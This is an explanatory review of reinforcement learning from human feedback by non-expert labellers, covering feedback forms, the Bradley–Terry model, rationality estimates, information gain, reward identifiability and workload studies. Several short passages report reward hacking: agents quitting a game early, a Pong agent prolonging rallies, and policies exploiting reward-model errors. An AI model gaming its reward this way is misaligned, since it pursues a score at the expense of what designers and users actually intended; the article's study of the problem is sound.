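# Human feedback from non-experts in reinforcement learning: how the interface shapes what people can provide and what it costs

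## What are labellers asked for, and how does a machine learn from their answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine towards behaviour that people judge to be good. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function turns that state and action into a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for picking actions, to maximise the total reward over a whole attempt.

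Somebody has to write the reward function. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard practice environment, the agent fires a simulated craft's engines to land it on a pad on the moon. The reward goes up as the craft nears the pad and slows, and down as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine thrust subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An attempt that scores at least 200 counts as a solution. A programmer chose all these figures, which was possible because the simulator already tracks distance, speed and tilt. Nobody has a comparable list for a landing that would feel comfortable to a passenger.

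Most tasks of practical interest are more like the comfortable landing. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. They also describe reward hacking, in which the written reward is slightly wrong and the agent finds behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. In one case they cite, agents quit a game early because staying in it risked negative rewards.

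People can often recognise a comfortable landing even if they cannot write a formula for it. But having a person score every action would not work, because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience and would have to wait for each score. RLHF therefore uses a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good people would find a piece of behaviour. People judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, the designers fit the reward model to these judgements, and the agent trains on the model's predictions.

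### One pass through the loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, and its procedure applies directly to the lander. The program cuts recordings of the untrained lander tumbling about into trajectory segments, here video clips one to two seconds long. A labeller sees two clips and presses the left or right arrow key for the better one, the up key for a tie, or the down key for "can't tell". The program stores a choice with its full weight on the preferred clip, splits the weight of a tie evenly, and discards "can't tell" answers. It then adjusts a neural network, the reward model, until the network's predictions fit the stored answers. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The improved agent produces new clips for the labeller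 to compare.

The program chooses which pairs to show labellers by fitting several reward models to different samples of their answers and picking the pairs on which the models disagree most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters more. When labellers made all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips presumably showed no such rallies, so labellers had no chance to mark them down.

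### The forms of feedback

Choosing between two clips is only one of the things a labeller can do. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted the established kinds of feedback into five classes. With the lander they look like this:

| Form | What the labeller does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Watches one landing and gives it four stars out of five | Quantitative |
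| Pairwise comparison | Watches two landings and picks the better | Comparative |
| Selection | Watches five landings and picks the best | Comparative |
| Ranking | Puts the five in order from best to worst | Comparative |
| Correction | Changes the engine thrust in the last seconds of a bad approach | Corrective |
| Demonstration | Flies a whole landing with the keyboard | Demonstrative |
| Explanation | Points out that the tilt at touchdown was the trouble | Descriptive |

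Nine dimensions underlie the classes. Three concern the person: whether they intend to evaluate, instruct, describe or do none of these (as when an onlooker winces), whether they express the feedback openly or leave it to be inferred, and whether they volunteer it or answer a query. Another three concern what the feedback is about, which may be one piece of behaviour or several in relation to each other, whole instances or single features, and something the labeller saw or imagined. The last three affect how the reward model is fitted. They are the length of the stretch of behaviour, the number of possible answers, and whether the agent has any other source of reward.

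Two of these distinctions probably matter most for non-experts. First, a rating is absolute, so the labeller has to decide what four stars means and apply that standard consistently over hundreds of clips, whereas in a comparison they judge one clip against the other. Second, all the forms from rating to ranking concern behaviour the labeller has just watched, but a demonstration has to be produced from scratch. Corrections fall in between, because the machine supplies the attempt and the labeller only has to imagine something better from a certain point on.

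Designers should also interpret feedback differently depending on whether people volunteer it. Metz and colleagues point out that a chatbot user who presses thumbs-down unprompted is likely to feel strongly, while a paid labeller gives feedback on everything they are shown. When someone gives no feedback, they may approve or may have stepped away.

The interface determines in advance much of what labellers can be asked for. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, an experimental interface in which labellers give ratings with a slider and make comparisons and rankings with a drag-and-drop list. The experimenter can switch each control on or off. They expect the quality of the answers to vary with the form of feedback, the task and the stage of training, and also with the labeller's personality, knowledge and effort, which are harder to separate.

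One mathematical framework covers all these forms of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two clips. In a demonstration, it is every flight the labeller could have flown. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen "stop here" over whatever the robot was about to do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this idea for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the approach, which is that nobody sees the set of options when it is implicit, so the designer may guess it wrongly. For example, if the keyboard controls are so coarse that every landing is jerky, a learner that counts smooth landings among the options will infer that the labeller prefers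 jerky ones.

### From an answer to a reward

For two clips A and B, the standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(labeller chooses A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

Here r(A) is the reward of clip A, summed over its frames, and the rationality coefficient β measures how consistently the labeller's choices follow the rewards. Dividing through by the numerator gives the equivalent form 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(A) − r(B)])).

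Suppose an upright landing is worth 2 to the labeller and a lopsided one 1. At β = 1 the labeller picks the upright landing with probability 0.73, and at β = 3 with probability 0.95. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the labeller never errs. (The formula takes a preference to express the summed reward of a clip, an assumption that has rivals.)

The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so landings worth 102 and 101 would produce the same 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude more generally that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. A reward model trained only on comparisons can rank landings, but it has no zero point, so its scores cannot show whether a landing is good enough.

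The difference also appears only multiplied by β, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a careful labeller who sees small differences from a careless one who sees large ones. Researchers have often set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated it instead. They gave the labeller four known rewards to follow, collected five answers for each, and computed the β that made those answers most likely. They argue for a separate value for each form of feedback, because demonstrating a task may be much harder than comparing two attempts at it.

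Setting β too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. Suppose the labeller picks the lopsided landing by mistake. Under the true rewards, that answer has probability 0.27 at β = 1, 0.05 at β = 3 and 0.00005 at β = 10. A learner with β fixed at 10 will therefore move away from the true rewards to fit the answer, rather than treat it as a mistake. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, overestimating β damaged the learned reward, while underestimating it did less harm. Christiano and colleagues guarded against mistakes by assuming that a tenth of all answers were random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

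Fitting the reward model means finding rewards that make the collected answers as probable as possible. The usual algorithm does this in steps. With β = 1, each step raises the preferred clip's reward and lowers the other's in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite answer. Suppose clips A and B both start with a reward of 0, and the step size is 1. The model then gives A a 0.5 probability of being preferred. When a labeller picks A, its reward rises to 0.5, B's falls to −0.5, and the probability for A becomes 0.73. If a second labeller also picks A, the rewards move by only 0.27 each, because the model had already given that answer a high probability. If the second labeller picks B, they move by 0.73 each, and the probability for A drops to 0.39. Real training takes much smaller steps and goes over all the answers many times, so with one vote for each clip, the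 probability would settle at 0.5.

In practice, the reward model computes rewards from features of the behaviour instead of storing one for each clip, so a few hundred labels can cover millions of frames. Suppose the lander's reward is a weighted sum of tilt and speed, with both weights starting at zero. Clip A has a tilt of 0.1 and clip B a tilt of 0.6. After the labeller picks A, the same step moves the tilt weight to 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.25. The speed weight stays at zero because the two clips have the same speed. A third clip that no one has judged, with a tilt of 0.8, now has a predicted reward of −0.2.

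Suppose clip A also has its engine off. The same label would then shift the weight on thrust as well, and the answer doesn't show which difference between the clips explains the labeller's choice. Kaufmann and colleagues report that reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons are prone to this kind of misattribution because each label carries so little information (at most one bit when there are two possible answers).

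### From keypresses to language models

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested an early system called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") on Tetris and on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Trainers watched the agent play and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program fitted a model of the trainer's approval and always took the action with the highest predicted approval. When the trainer pressed no key, the program did not update the model, since the trainer might have stopped paying attention. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to respond to a single action, so the program spread each keypress over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

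By their third game, the Tetris agents trained by people were clearing about 66 lines, when the other learning programs in the comparison had managed 5 or none. Some of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so human training improved early performance but did not lead to the highest eventual scores.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preferences as an alternative to scores in 2011. Christiano and colleagues then scaled the method to deep neural networks, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They used 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On the robotics tasks, training on 700 labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, and in most cases human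 labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated labels to equally efficient.

Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car and the score did not.

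Language models fit the same scheme, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. In the now-standard sequence that Liu and colleagues describe, a model that has already learned to predict text first imitates demonstrations, which are responses that people wrote. Labellers then compare pairs of the model's responses, and a reward model learns from their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to increase the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model produced by the imitation stage. The penalty is included because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit the reward model's errors.

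Several newer methods shorten or replace parts of this sequence. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Other methods get feedback from another AI model, or from an automatic check when an answer can be verified. One reason Liu and colleagues give for collecting comparisons is that tone, politeness and creativity have no such check and no single correct response to imitate.

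### Who counts as a non-expert, and what counts as a cost

Papers use "non-expert" for labellers who lack special training in machine learning, in the task at hand, or in both. A non-expert who judges aircraft landings could be a retired pilot who knows nothing about neural networks, a machine learning researcher who has never flown, or a worker hired for the afternoon who lacks both kinds of knowledge.

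The contractors who gave feedback to Christiano and colleagues did not know the environments or the algorithm, but they had written criteria. For a one-legged hopping robot, the instructions were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. These instructions are close to a reward function in plain English, so the experiment tested people's ability to apply someone else's standard more than their ability to convey their own. The Atari contractors also had to play each game for five minutes before judging it. The paper's most striking result, a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, came from the researchers' own feedback.

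TAMER's trainers are a better test of whether people need to know about computing, since at least a quarter of them could not program. In Mountain Car, the four without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. Four people are too few to settle much, but their result contrasts with a joke in an email Knox and Stone (2009) sent to AI students. The email offered vodka or a dinner for the best Tetris player and said that rivals from outside computer science "probably can't put up a fight".

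Collecting feedback uses several resources, and a method can use less of one but more of another. Time per answer is the easiest to measure. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average. With very short clips, people took a while to work out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time grew steadily with clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips in this range.

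The cost of labelling depends on how long it takes. For an Atari game, about 5,000 labels took roughly five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The same labels from a specialist paid $100 an hour would have cost $500.

A minute of flying a lander by hand may take more effort than a minute of picking clips, and researchers measure this mental and physical workload with questionnaires.

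Reports omit the time spent teaching labellers the task more often than any other part of the labelling effort. Knox and Stone read the instructions aloud to Tetris trainers with no computing background, and estimated ten minutes of practice for fifteen minutes of actual training. AI students who trained the Mountain Car agent first had to drive the car themselves until they knew what a near-optimal run looked like. The $36 for an Atari game pays for the labellers' answers but not for the five minutes they spent playing. Each labeller needs this preparation only once, so it adds the most time per answer when a project takes a few answers each from many people.

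Labellers who judge a language model's responses spend much of their time reading, because they have to understand the prompt first. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work suggesting that asking labellers to choose among more than two responses yields more information for each prompt they read.

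## How much can a single answer tell the learner?

A labeller has two possible answers when comparing two landings and ten when rating one landing from one to ten. The more answers a form of feedback allows, the further a single answer can narrow down the reward. Information theory measures this in bits. The learner gains one bit from the answer to a yes/no question if it had assigned both answers equal probability. With n possible answers, it gains at most log₂ n bits on average, and it gains that much only if all n were equally likely beforehand and the labeller makes no mistakes.

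| Form of feedback | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Selection of the best of four | 4 | 2 |
| Rating from one to ten | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ranking of four | 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 | 4.6 |
| Demonstration of 20 steps, four actions per step | 4²⁰, about a trillion | 40 |

A ranking of four landings gives the results of all six pairwise comparisons among them, but it carries at most 4.6 bits, not 6, because some results follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

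Real answers provide less information than these maximums, even when labellers make no mistakes. A labeller who only gives 7, 8 or 9 on the ten-point scale provides at most 1.6 bits per rating. If the learner is already 90% sure that the labeller will prefer clip A, the answer provides 0.47 bits on average. The learner also can't gain more information about the reward than it is missing. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it had 1,000 candidate rewards to choose from, so a demonstration of any length could provide at most about 10 bits about the reward. Many of the 40 bits in a demonstration are irrelevant to the reward, such as which of two equally good routes the pilot took.

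### What mistakes cost

Suppose a passenger minds either tilt or speed, and the learner assigns each a probability of 50%, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. It asks a labeller to choose between a landing that is upright but fast and one that is slow but tilted. If labellers answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, the answer raises the probability of the possibility it supports to 90%. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the answer provides 0.53 bits of information. If labellers are right 70% of the time, 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain, and the answer provides only 0.12 bits.

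It takes at least five answers from a labeller who is right 70% of the time to match one from a labeller who is right 90% of the time. At 50%, the answers carry no information. Below 50%, they become informative again, provided the learner knows that the labeller is usually wrong. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits per answer, the same as someone who is right 90% of the time, because the learner can reverse each answer.

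Forms of feedback with more options can tolerate more error. If a labeller's rating on a ten-point scale is equally likely to be the number they should have given or either of its neighbours, about 1.7 of the 3.3 bits remain, which is still more than the one bit a perfect comparison provides. This calculation does not show how large people's rating errors are or whether they drift over time.

### One formula for comparisons, demonstrations and stop commands

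A fixed error rate treats all questions alike, although people make more mistakes when the options are close. The reward-rational choice framework allows for this, and Jeon and colleagues believe that it fits many forms of feedback, though not all. It gives the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options C:

P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

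In the formula, ψ is the grounding function, which maps each option to the behaviour it represents. The formula includes ψ because a reward function scores behaviour and can't directly score an option such as pressing an off switch.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by imagining a person who settles for "good enough" and on average falls short of the best option by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the exponential form is the one that assumes nothing further about the person (the maximum-entropy pattern). A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

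In a comparison, each of the two clips stands only for itself, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. If the landings are worth 2 and 1, the probability that the person picks the better one is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3.

**Demonstration.** Each flight again stands for itself, but C now contains every flight the person could have flown. Suppose there are 100, of which the best is worth 2 and the other 99 are worth 1. The probability that the person flies the best one is 0.03 at β = 1, 0.17 at β = 3 and above 0.99 at β = 10. The best flight has the same advantage over each alternative as in the comparison, but there are now 99 alternatives.

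**Stop command.** A household robot is carrying soup across a carpet, and its owner can press the off switch or do nothing. Doing nothing counts as choosing the robot's planned route, and pressing the switch counts as choosing the route so far followed by standing still. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that carrying on is worth 2 more than stopping or 2 less. With β = 1, the owner would press the switch with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so a press makes the robot 88% sure that stopping is better. If the owner watches and does nothing, the robot becomes 88% sure that carrying on is better.

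Ghosal and colleagues instead treat a stop as a choice of when to halt a planned route. A 25-step plan then offers 26 options, which raises the maximum information a stop can give from 1 bit to 4.7 bits. The increase comes only from the designer's assumption about what the person was choosing between, since the button is the same.

In all three cases the learner updates its beliefs by multiplying the probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The information gain of a question is the amount by which the learner expects this update to reduce its uncertainty. Dividing the gain by the time an answer takes gives the information rate. Jeon and colleagues add that the form of feedback may itself be informative when people can choose it. If an owner switches the robot off instead of nudging it onto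 a better path, that suggests nothing about the route was worth keeping.

### What happens when the learner misjudges β

All these calculations depend on β, and Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when the learner has the wrong value. Their simulated labellers gave feedback on routes across a grid of 100 tiles in four colours. Each colour had a reward that the learner had to infer. One learner assumed β = 1, another fitted β to answers about known rewards, and a third was given the true value. With very noisy labellers, the learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse than the one that fitted β, which did nearly as well as the one given the true value.

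As the previous section mentioned, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with three proofs. If people never err, the true reward fits their answers at least as well as any other reward, whatever β the learner assumes, so assuming a low β only makes the learner less confident. As the assumed β rises, the learner concentrates its belief on fewer rewards. If someone makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

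The asymmetry arises, for example, when a labeller answers ten comparisons, each between landings whose true rewards differ by 1, and gets nine right. The learner compares the true reward with the theory that the labeller has no preference and is tossing a coin. If the learner assumes β = 2.2, which corresponds to 90% accuracy, the answers favour the true reward by 40 to 1. At β = 1 they favour it by 16 to 1, so the learner is less sure but still right. At β = 10 they favour the coin-toss theory by more than 20 to 1, because a labeller that reliable would almost never make even one mistake.

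The formula also assumes that mistakes are random, but people have systematic biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic or biased in other ways. When the learner treated these biases as random noise with a fixed β, its beliefs about the reward were sometimes worse than before it had seen any behaviour.

Fitting β partly corrects this problem. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and focused too much on the most intense moments. They measured regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that an agent misses by following the learned reward. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. But fitting β made little difference for over-optimistic demonstrators.

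### When a comparison carries more than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people the same β for every form of feedback and calculated the information gain of the best available question of each form. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons overtook them when people were very noisy, even though the ceiling is 1 bit for a comparison and 40 bits for a demonstration.

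The reason is that a noisy demonstrator can go wrong in many more ways. Suppose the learner has four candidate rewards, and therefore 2 bits to gain, and that 100 flights are possible. Each candidate reward gives 1 point to one particular flight, a different one for each candidate, and 0 to all the others. The remaining 96 flights score 0 whichever candidate is true, so seeing one of them teaches the learner nothing. A demonstrator chooses among all 100 flights. A comparison offers two of the four that matter. The formula then gives these information gains in bits:

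| β | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.99 |

At β = 1, the demonstrator flies one of the 96 uninformative flights 94% of the time. The comparison avoids these because the question's designer has already picked two informative flights. At β = 10, the demonstrator almost always flies the right one, which identifies the correct reward among all four candidates, whereas the comparison can only concern two of them. The β at which the two methods are equally informative depends on the number of candidate rewards and uninformative flights. More candidate rewards make a comparison more likely to ask about the wrong two, and more uninformative flights make a demonstration more likely to teach the learner nothing.

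The table still flatters demonstrations in one respect, because it gives both forms the same β, which in practice is probably lower for demonstrations.

Ghosal and colleagues built such a difference into a small user study. Seven people aged 21 to 58 each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons on the coloured grid, five of each for each of five rewards. The screen displayed the points for each colour, so participants followed a stated reward rather than their own taste. To demonstrate, they steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept moving in its last direction if they pressed nothing. They could take as long as they liked over the comparisons, which showed both routes on a map and a count of the steps spent on each colour.

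For each of the five rewards, the researchers fitted β to a participant's answers about the other four and then tried to recover the fifth, for 35 trials in all. Fitting β instead of assuming β = 1 improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose which form of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), since a learner that overestimates how informative demonstrations are will keep requesting them.

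The sample of seven people is small, and if the tests treated the 35 trials as independent, the p-values are too low. The study also cannot show that people are generally worse at demonstrating, because the researchers deliberately made the controls difficult. But it supports treating β as a property of the person and the interface together. The same seven people would presumably have had a higher β for demonstrations if the marker had waited for them.

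### Six forms of feedback in simulation

Information gain measures what the learner knows about the reward, but a designer ultimately cares about how well the agent performs. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six forms of simulated feedback in ten environments: six simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, three driving tasks and one robot arm. The forms were ratings from one to ten, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between two descriptions. A description gave a score to a typical situation and action ("moments like this are worth 0.8"). Each reward model learned from about 10,000 answers of a single form.

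With error-free feedback, the two descriptive forms generally trained the best agents, with some exceptions, such as the swimming body, for which demonstrations worked best. Other forms matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF, across the environments. But when the researchers cut the number of answers, performance fell less with comparisons than with ratings or descriptions.

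The researchers then added random noise to the rewards behind the simulated answers, so that a comparison flipped whenever the noise reversed the order of its two clips. They checked how closely each learned reward still tracked the true one. Noise weakened this match more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions, so descriptions' lead grew. Rewards learned from demonstrations had tracked the true reward less closely to begin with, but noise affected them less, so the gap between them and comparisons narrowed. Noise affected the agents' performance less consistently, and moderate noise sometimes improved it, particularly with corrections. In the humanoid environment, agents came close to expert performance using learned rewards that barely resembled the true one.

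The success of descriptions is of limited use to a designer because the feedback was simulated. Each description gave the average true reward for a cluster of similar moments, so 10,000 of them together nearly specified the reward function. A comparison gave at most one bit of information about which of two clips, each up to 50 steps long, had the higher total reward. No labeller could state that a certain combination of joint angles and motor forces has a reward of 0.8, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult. The simulated noise was also simple. For demonstrations, it consisted of small random changes to recorded positions and actions, unlike the errors of a person who reacts late or misunderstands the controls. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons are not inherently the best feedback for training a reward model, but it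 cannot show which form is best when people supply the answers.

Metz and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of all six reward models. The combination did as well as the best single model in one environment, but no better than a typical single model in another.

### What no number of answers can reveal

More answers can compensate for noise, but some rewards can't be told apart however many answers the learner collects, because they would produce exactly the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards these are for each kind of feedback in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

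For example, comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. Suppose the learned reward for the lander is 5 points too high in every frame. Two 30-frame clips then gain 150 points each, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does every answer. This error is harmless if all flights last equally long. Otherwise, an agent that earns points in every frame may prefer hovering to landing, and one that loses points in every frame may prefer a quick crash.

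Clips of unequal length would expose the error, because a 30-frame clip gains 100 points more than a 10-frame clip. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If labellers compare stretches of any length, including a single step against nothing, and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, then unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible step. Whether the level can be recovered therefore depends on the interface, and it can't be recovered from one that only shows pairs of equally long clips. The proof doesn't establish whether people could give sensible answers to "this clip or nothing?"

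Their result also depends on labellers making mistakes. A labeller who never errs always prefers a perfect landing, whether the alternative is a slightly worse landing or a fatal crash. From such answers the learner can work out the order of the landings but not how far apart they are. A labeller who errs in the way the formula describes picks the perfect landing over the slightly worse one 73% of the time and over the crash 95% of the time. From those frequencies the learner can work out that the second gap is three times the first.

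Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit in demonstrations. In their driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars in the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the manoeuvre gave the learner almost no information (0.006 of a possible 2 bits). A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake when the reward strongly favoured speed and merged otherwise, which gave the learner about 1 bit. But the learner had an exact model of the driver's short-sightedness, which nobody has for a real person.

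When an agent has to take a risk, it matters how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a lander can either make a rough landing for certain or attempt a manoeuvre that ends half the time in a perfect landing and half the time in a crash. If a perfect landing is worth 3 and a crash is worth 0, the manoeuvre is worth 1.5 on average. That makes it the better option if a rough landing is worth 1, but the worse option if a rough landing is worth 2. The outcomes rank in the same order either way, so even error-free comparisons between single landings can't show which option is better, but asking people to choose between the certain rough landing and the gamble would.

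The same problem arises in training language models when one kind of improvement has to be traded against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a choice between a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and a model that has better style on two others. Counting wins favours the second model. The paper proves that no training method that receives only "A is better than B" can always pick the model people would prefer overall. In principle, a learner could infer the strength of a preference from how often labellers disagree, as Skalse and colleagues show, but preference datasets usually contain only one judgement for each pair. Labellers would also be nearly unanimous about both an obvious spelling mistake and the medical error, so their rate of disagreement would barely distinguish the two.

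Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and estimated that each took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In a test with two models that differed on only three prompts, labellers could say directly which model they preferred. Training on the stated amounts picked that model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain comparisons. In a full training run, the two methods produced the preferred response equally often (about 51% of the time), but training on the stated amounts gave better results where labellers had said the difference mattered most, and worse results on matters of style. The labellers in the three-prompt test were experienced, and no money changed hands, so it remains unclear how well non-experts would make these judgements.

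Demonstrations leave out different information. A perfect demonstration shows which behaviour is best but not how much worse the alternatives are. A noisy demonstrator's errors do reveal this, but even they cannot reveal potential shaping, a bonus that the agent receives on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Suppose a reward model adds 10 points when the lander comes within a metre of the pad and subtracts 10 when it moves away again. Circling in and out earns nothing extra, so the same flights remain best and the demonstrations look the same (leaving aside the usual discount on later rewards).

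Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of these gaps do no harm as long as the agent works in the environment where people gave the feedback, because all the rewards that fit the feedback lead to the same behaviour there. Error-free comparisons are the exception, for the reason shown in the risky landing example. The guarantee can fail when the environment changes, for example when a designer learns the reward in a simulator and then uses it on a real craft whose engines respond differently. If the reward can depend on where each action leads, two rewards that led to exactly the same behaviour in the simulator may lead to opposite actions on the real craft. Combining several forms of feedback within a single environment has limited benefit, because most forms leave similar things undetermined. Collecting answers in several environments is more promising.

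## Which kinds of feedback do people find slow, tiring or confusing?

Simulated labellers answer instantly and never get bored. With real people, a form of feedback that provides many bits of information per answer can still be a poor choice if each answer takes a minute, or if labellers give up after ten.

### How researchers measure burden

The simplest measure is response time, from when a question appears to when the labeller submits an answer. A designer needs it to calculate the information rate, but a slow answer may result from a hard question or a long video.

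A secondary task measures how much attention the main task leaves spare. While labellers answer questions, they also press a key whenever they see a signal, such as a circle on the screen turning pink. If the questions take up most of their attention, they react more slowly. This gives readings throughout the task, but *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* points out that the extra task is disruptive and adds to the labellers' mental load. *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) also found a clear lack of standardisation in how studies design these tasks.

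Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people directly about their experience. On NASA-TLX, designed for aircraft pilots, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The recommended version averages the six ratings into one score from 0 to 100. On the System Usability Scale, people rate how far they agree with statements about a system, such as that it was easy to use.

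NASA-TLX scores are hard to interpret, and *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) recommends caution with the questionnaire. It cites evidence that the steps between scores are unequal, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more work than a score of 60. In two samples, people who only had to wait still scored 12 and 15.

Different measures of the same task, such as reported workload and performance, often give different results. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) lists ten measures of performance on demanding tasks, such as watching for rare signals, from studies of 101 to 342 people each. People who reported a higher workload performed worse on only four of the ten. One reason is that people can keep up their performance by trying harder.

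Another reason is that the measures respond to different aspects of the load. Suppose that comparing clips has a load of 3 out of 10 and takes 40 minutes, while flying a lander has a load of 6 and takes 10 minutes. Flying is twice as intense, but comparing involves twice as much total work (3 × 40 = 120, against 6 × 10 = 60). Reaction times reflect intensity, and a stopwatch records duration. According to Babaei and colleagues, it is unclear how much intensity and duration each influence a questionnaire score.

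Giving feedback can feel less tiring even when it takes longer. In *PREFAB* (2026), people labelled their own emotions during a recorded session, either continuously or only at selected moments with a preview before each. Many found labelling selected moments much less tiring, although with previews it sometimes took 136% of the length of the full recording.

### Four ways to teach a lander

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four forms of feedback with 144 crowd workers aged 18 to 70. Half worked on a lunar lander that had to land upright between two flags, and half on one-word captions for photographs. Each person answered five questions in each form, with the order of the forms balanced across participants.

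| Form (the researchers' name) | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (showing) | Fly a landing with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Rating (categorizing) | Give one video a thumbs up or down | Give one caption a thumbs up or down |
| Pairwise comparison (sorting) | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Marking the best part (evaluating) | Select the best stretch of a video with a slider | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

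Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. They stated their confidence after each answer and rated each form for mental effort, frustration, complexity and ease of use. At the end, they ranked the four forms.

Marking the best part took the longest in both the lander and caption tasks. Participants also found it the most mentally demanding, frustrating and needlessly complex, and they ranked it last. Demonstrations and ratings were generally the easiest. In the lander task, comparisons took longer than demonstrations and ratings and felt harder than ratings, presumably in part because participants had to watch two videos. Comparisons were not significantly slower in the caption task, where each caption takes only a moment to read.

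The rest of the ranking depended on the task. Lander participants preferred demonstrations, then comparisons, then ratings, and caption participants had the reverse order. Lander participants preferred comparisons to ratings even though they found comparisons slower and harder, so people don't simply prefer whatever is least work. The lander group may have ranked demonstrations first because flying a lander is a game.

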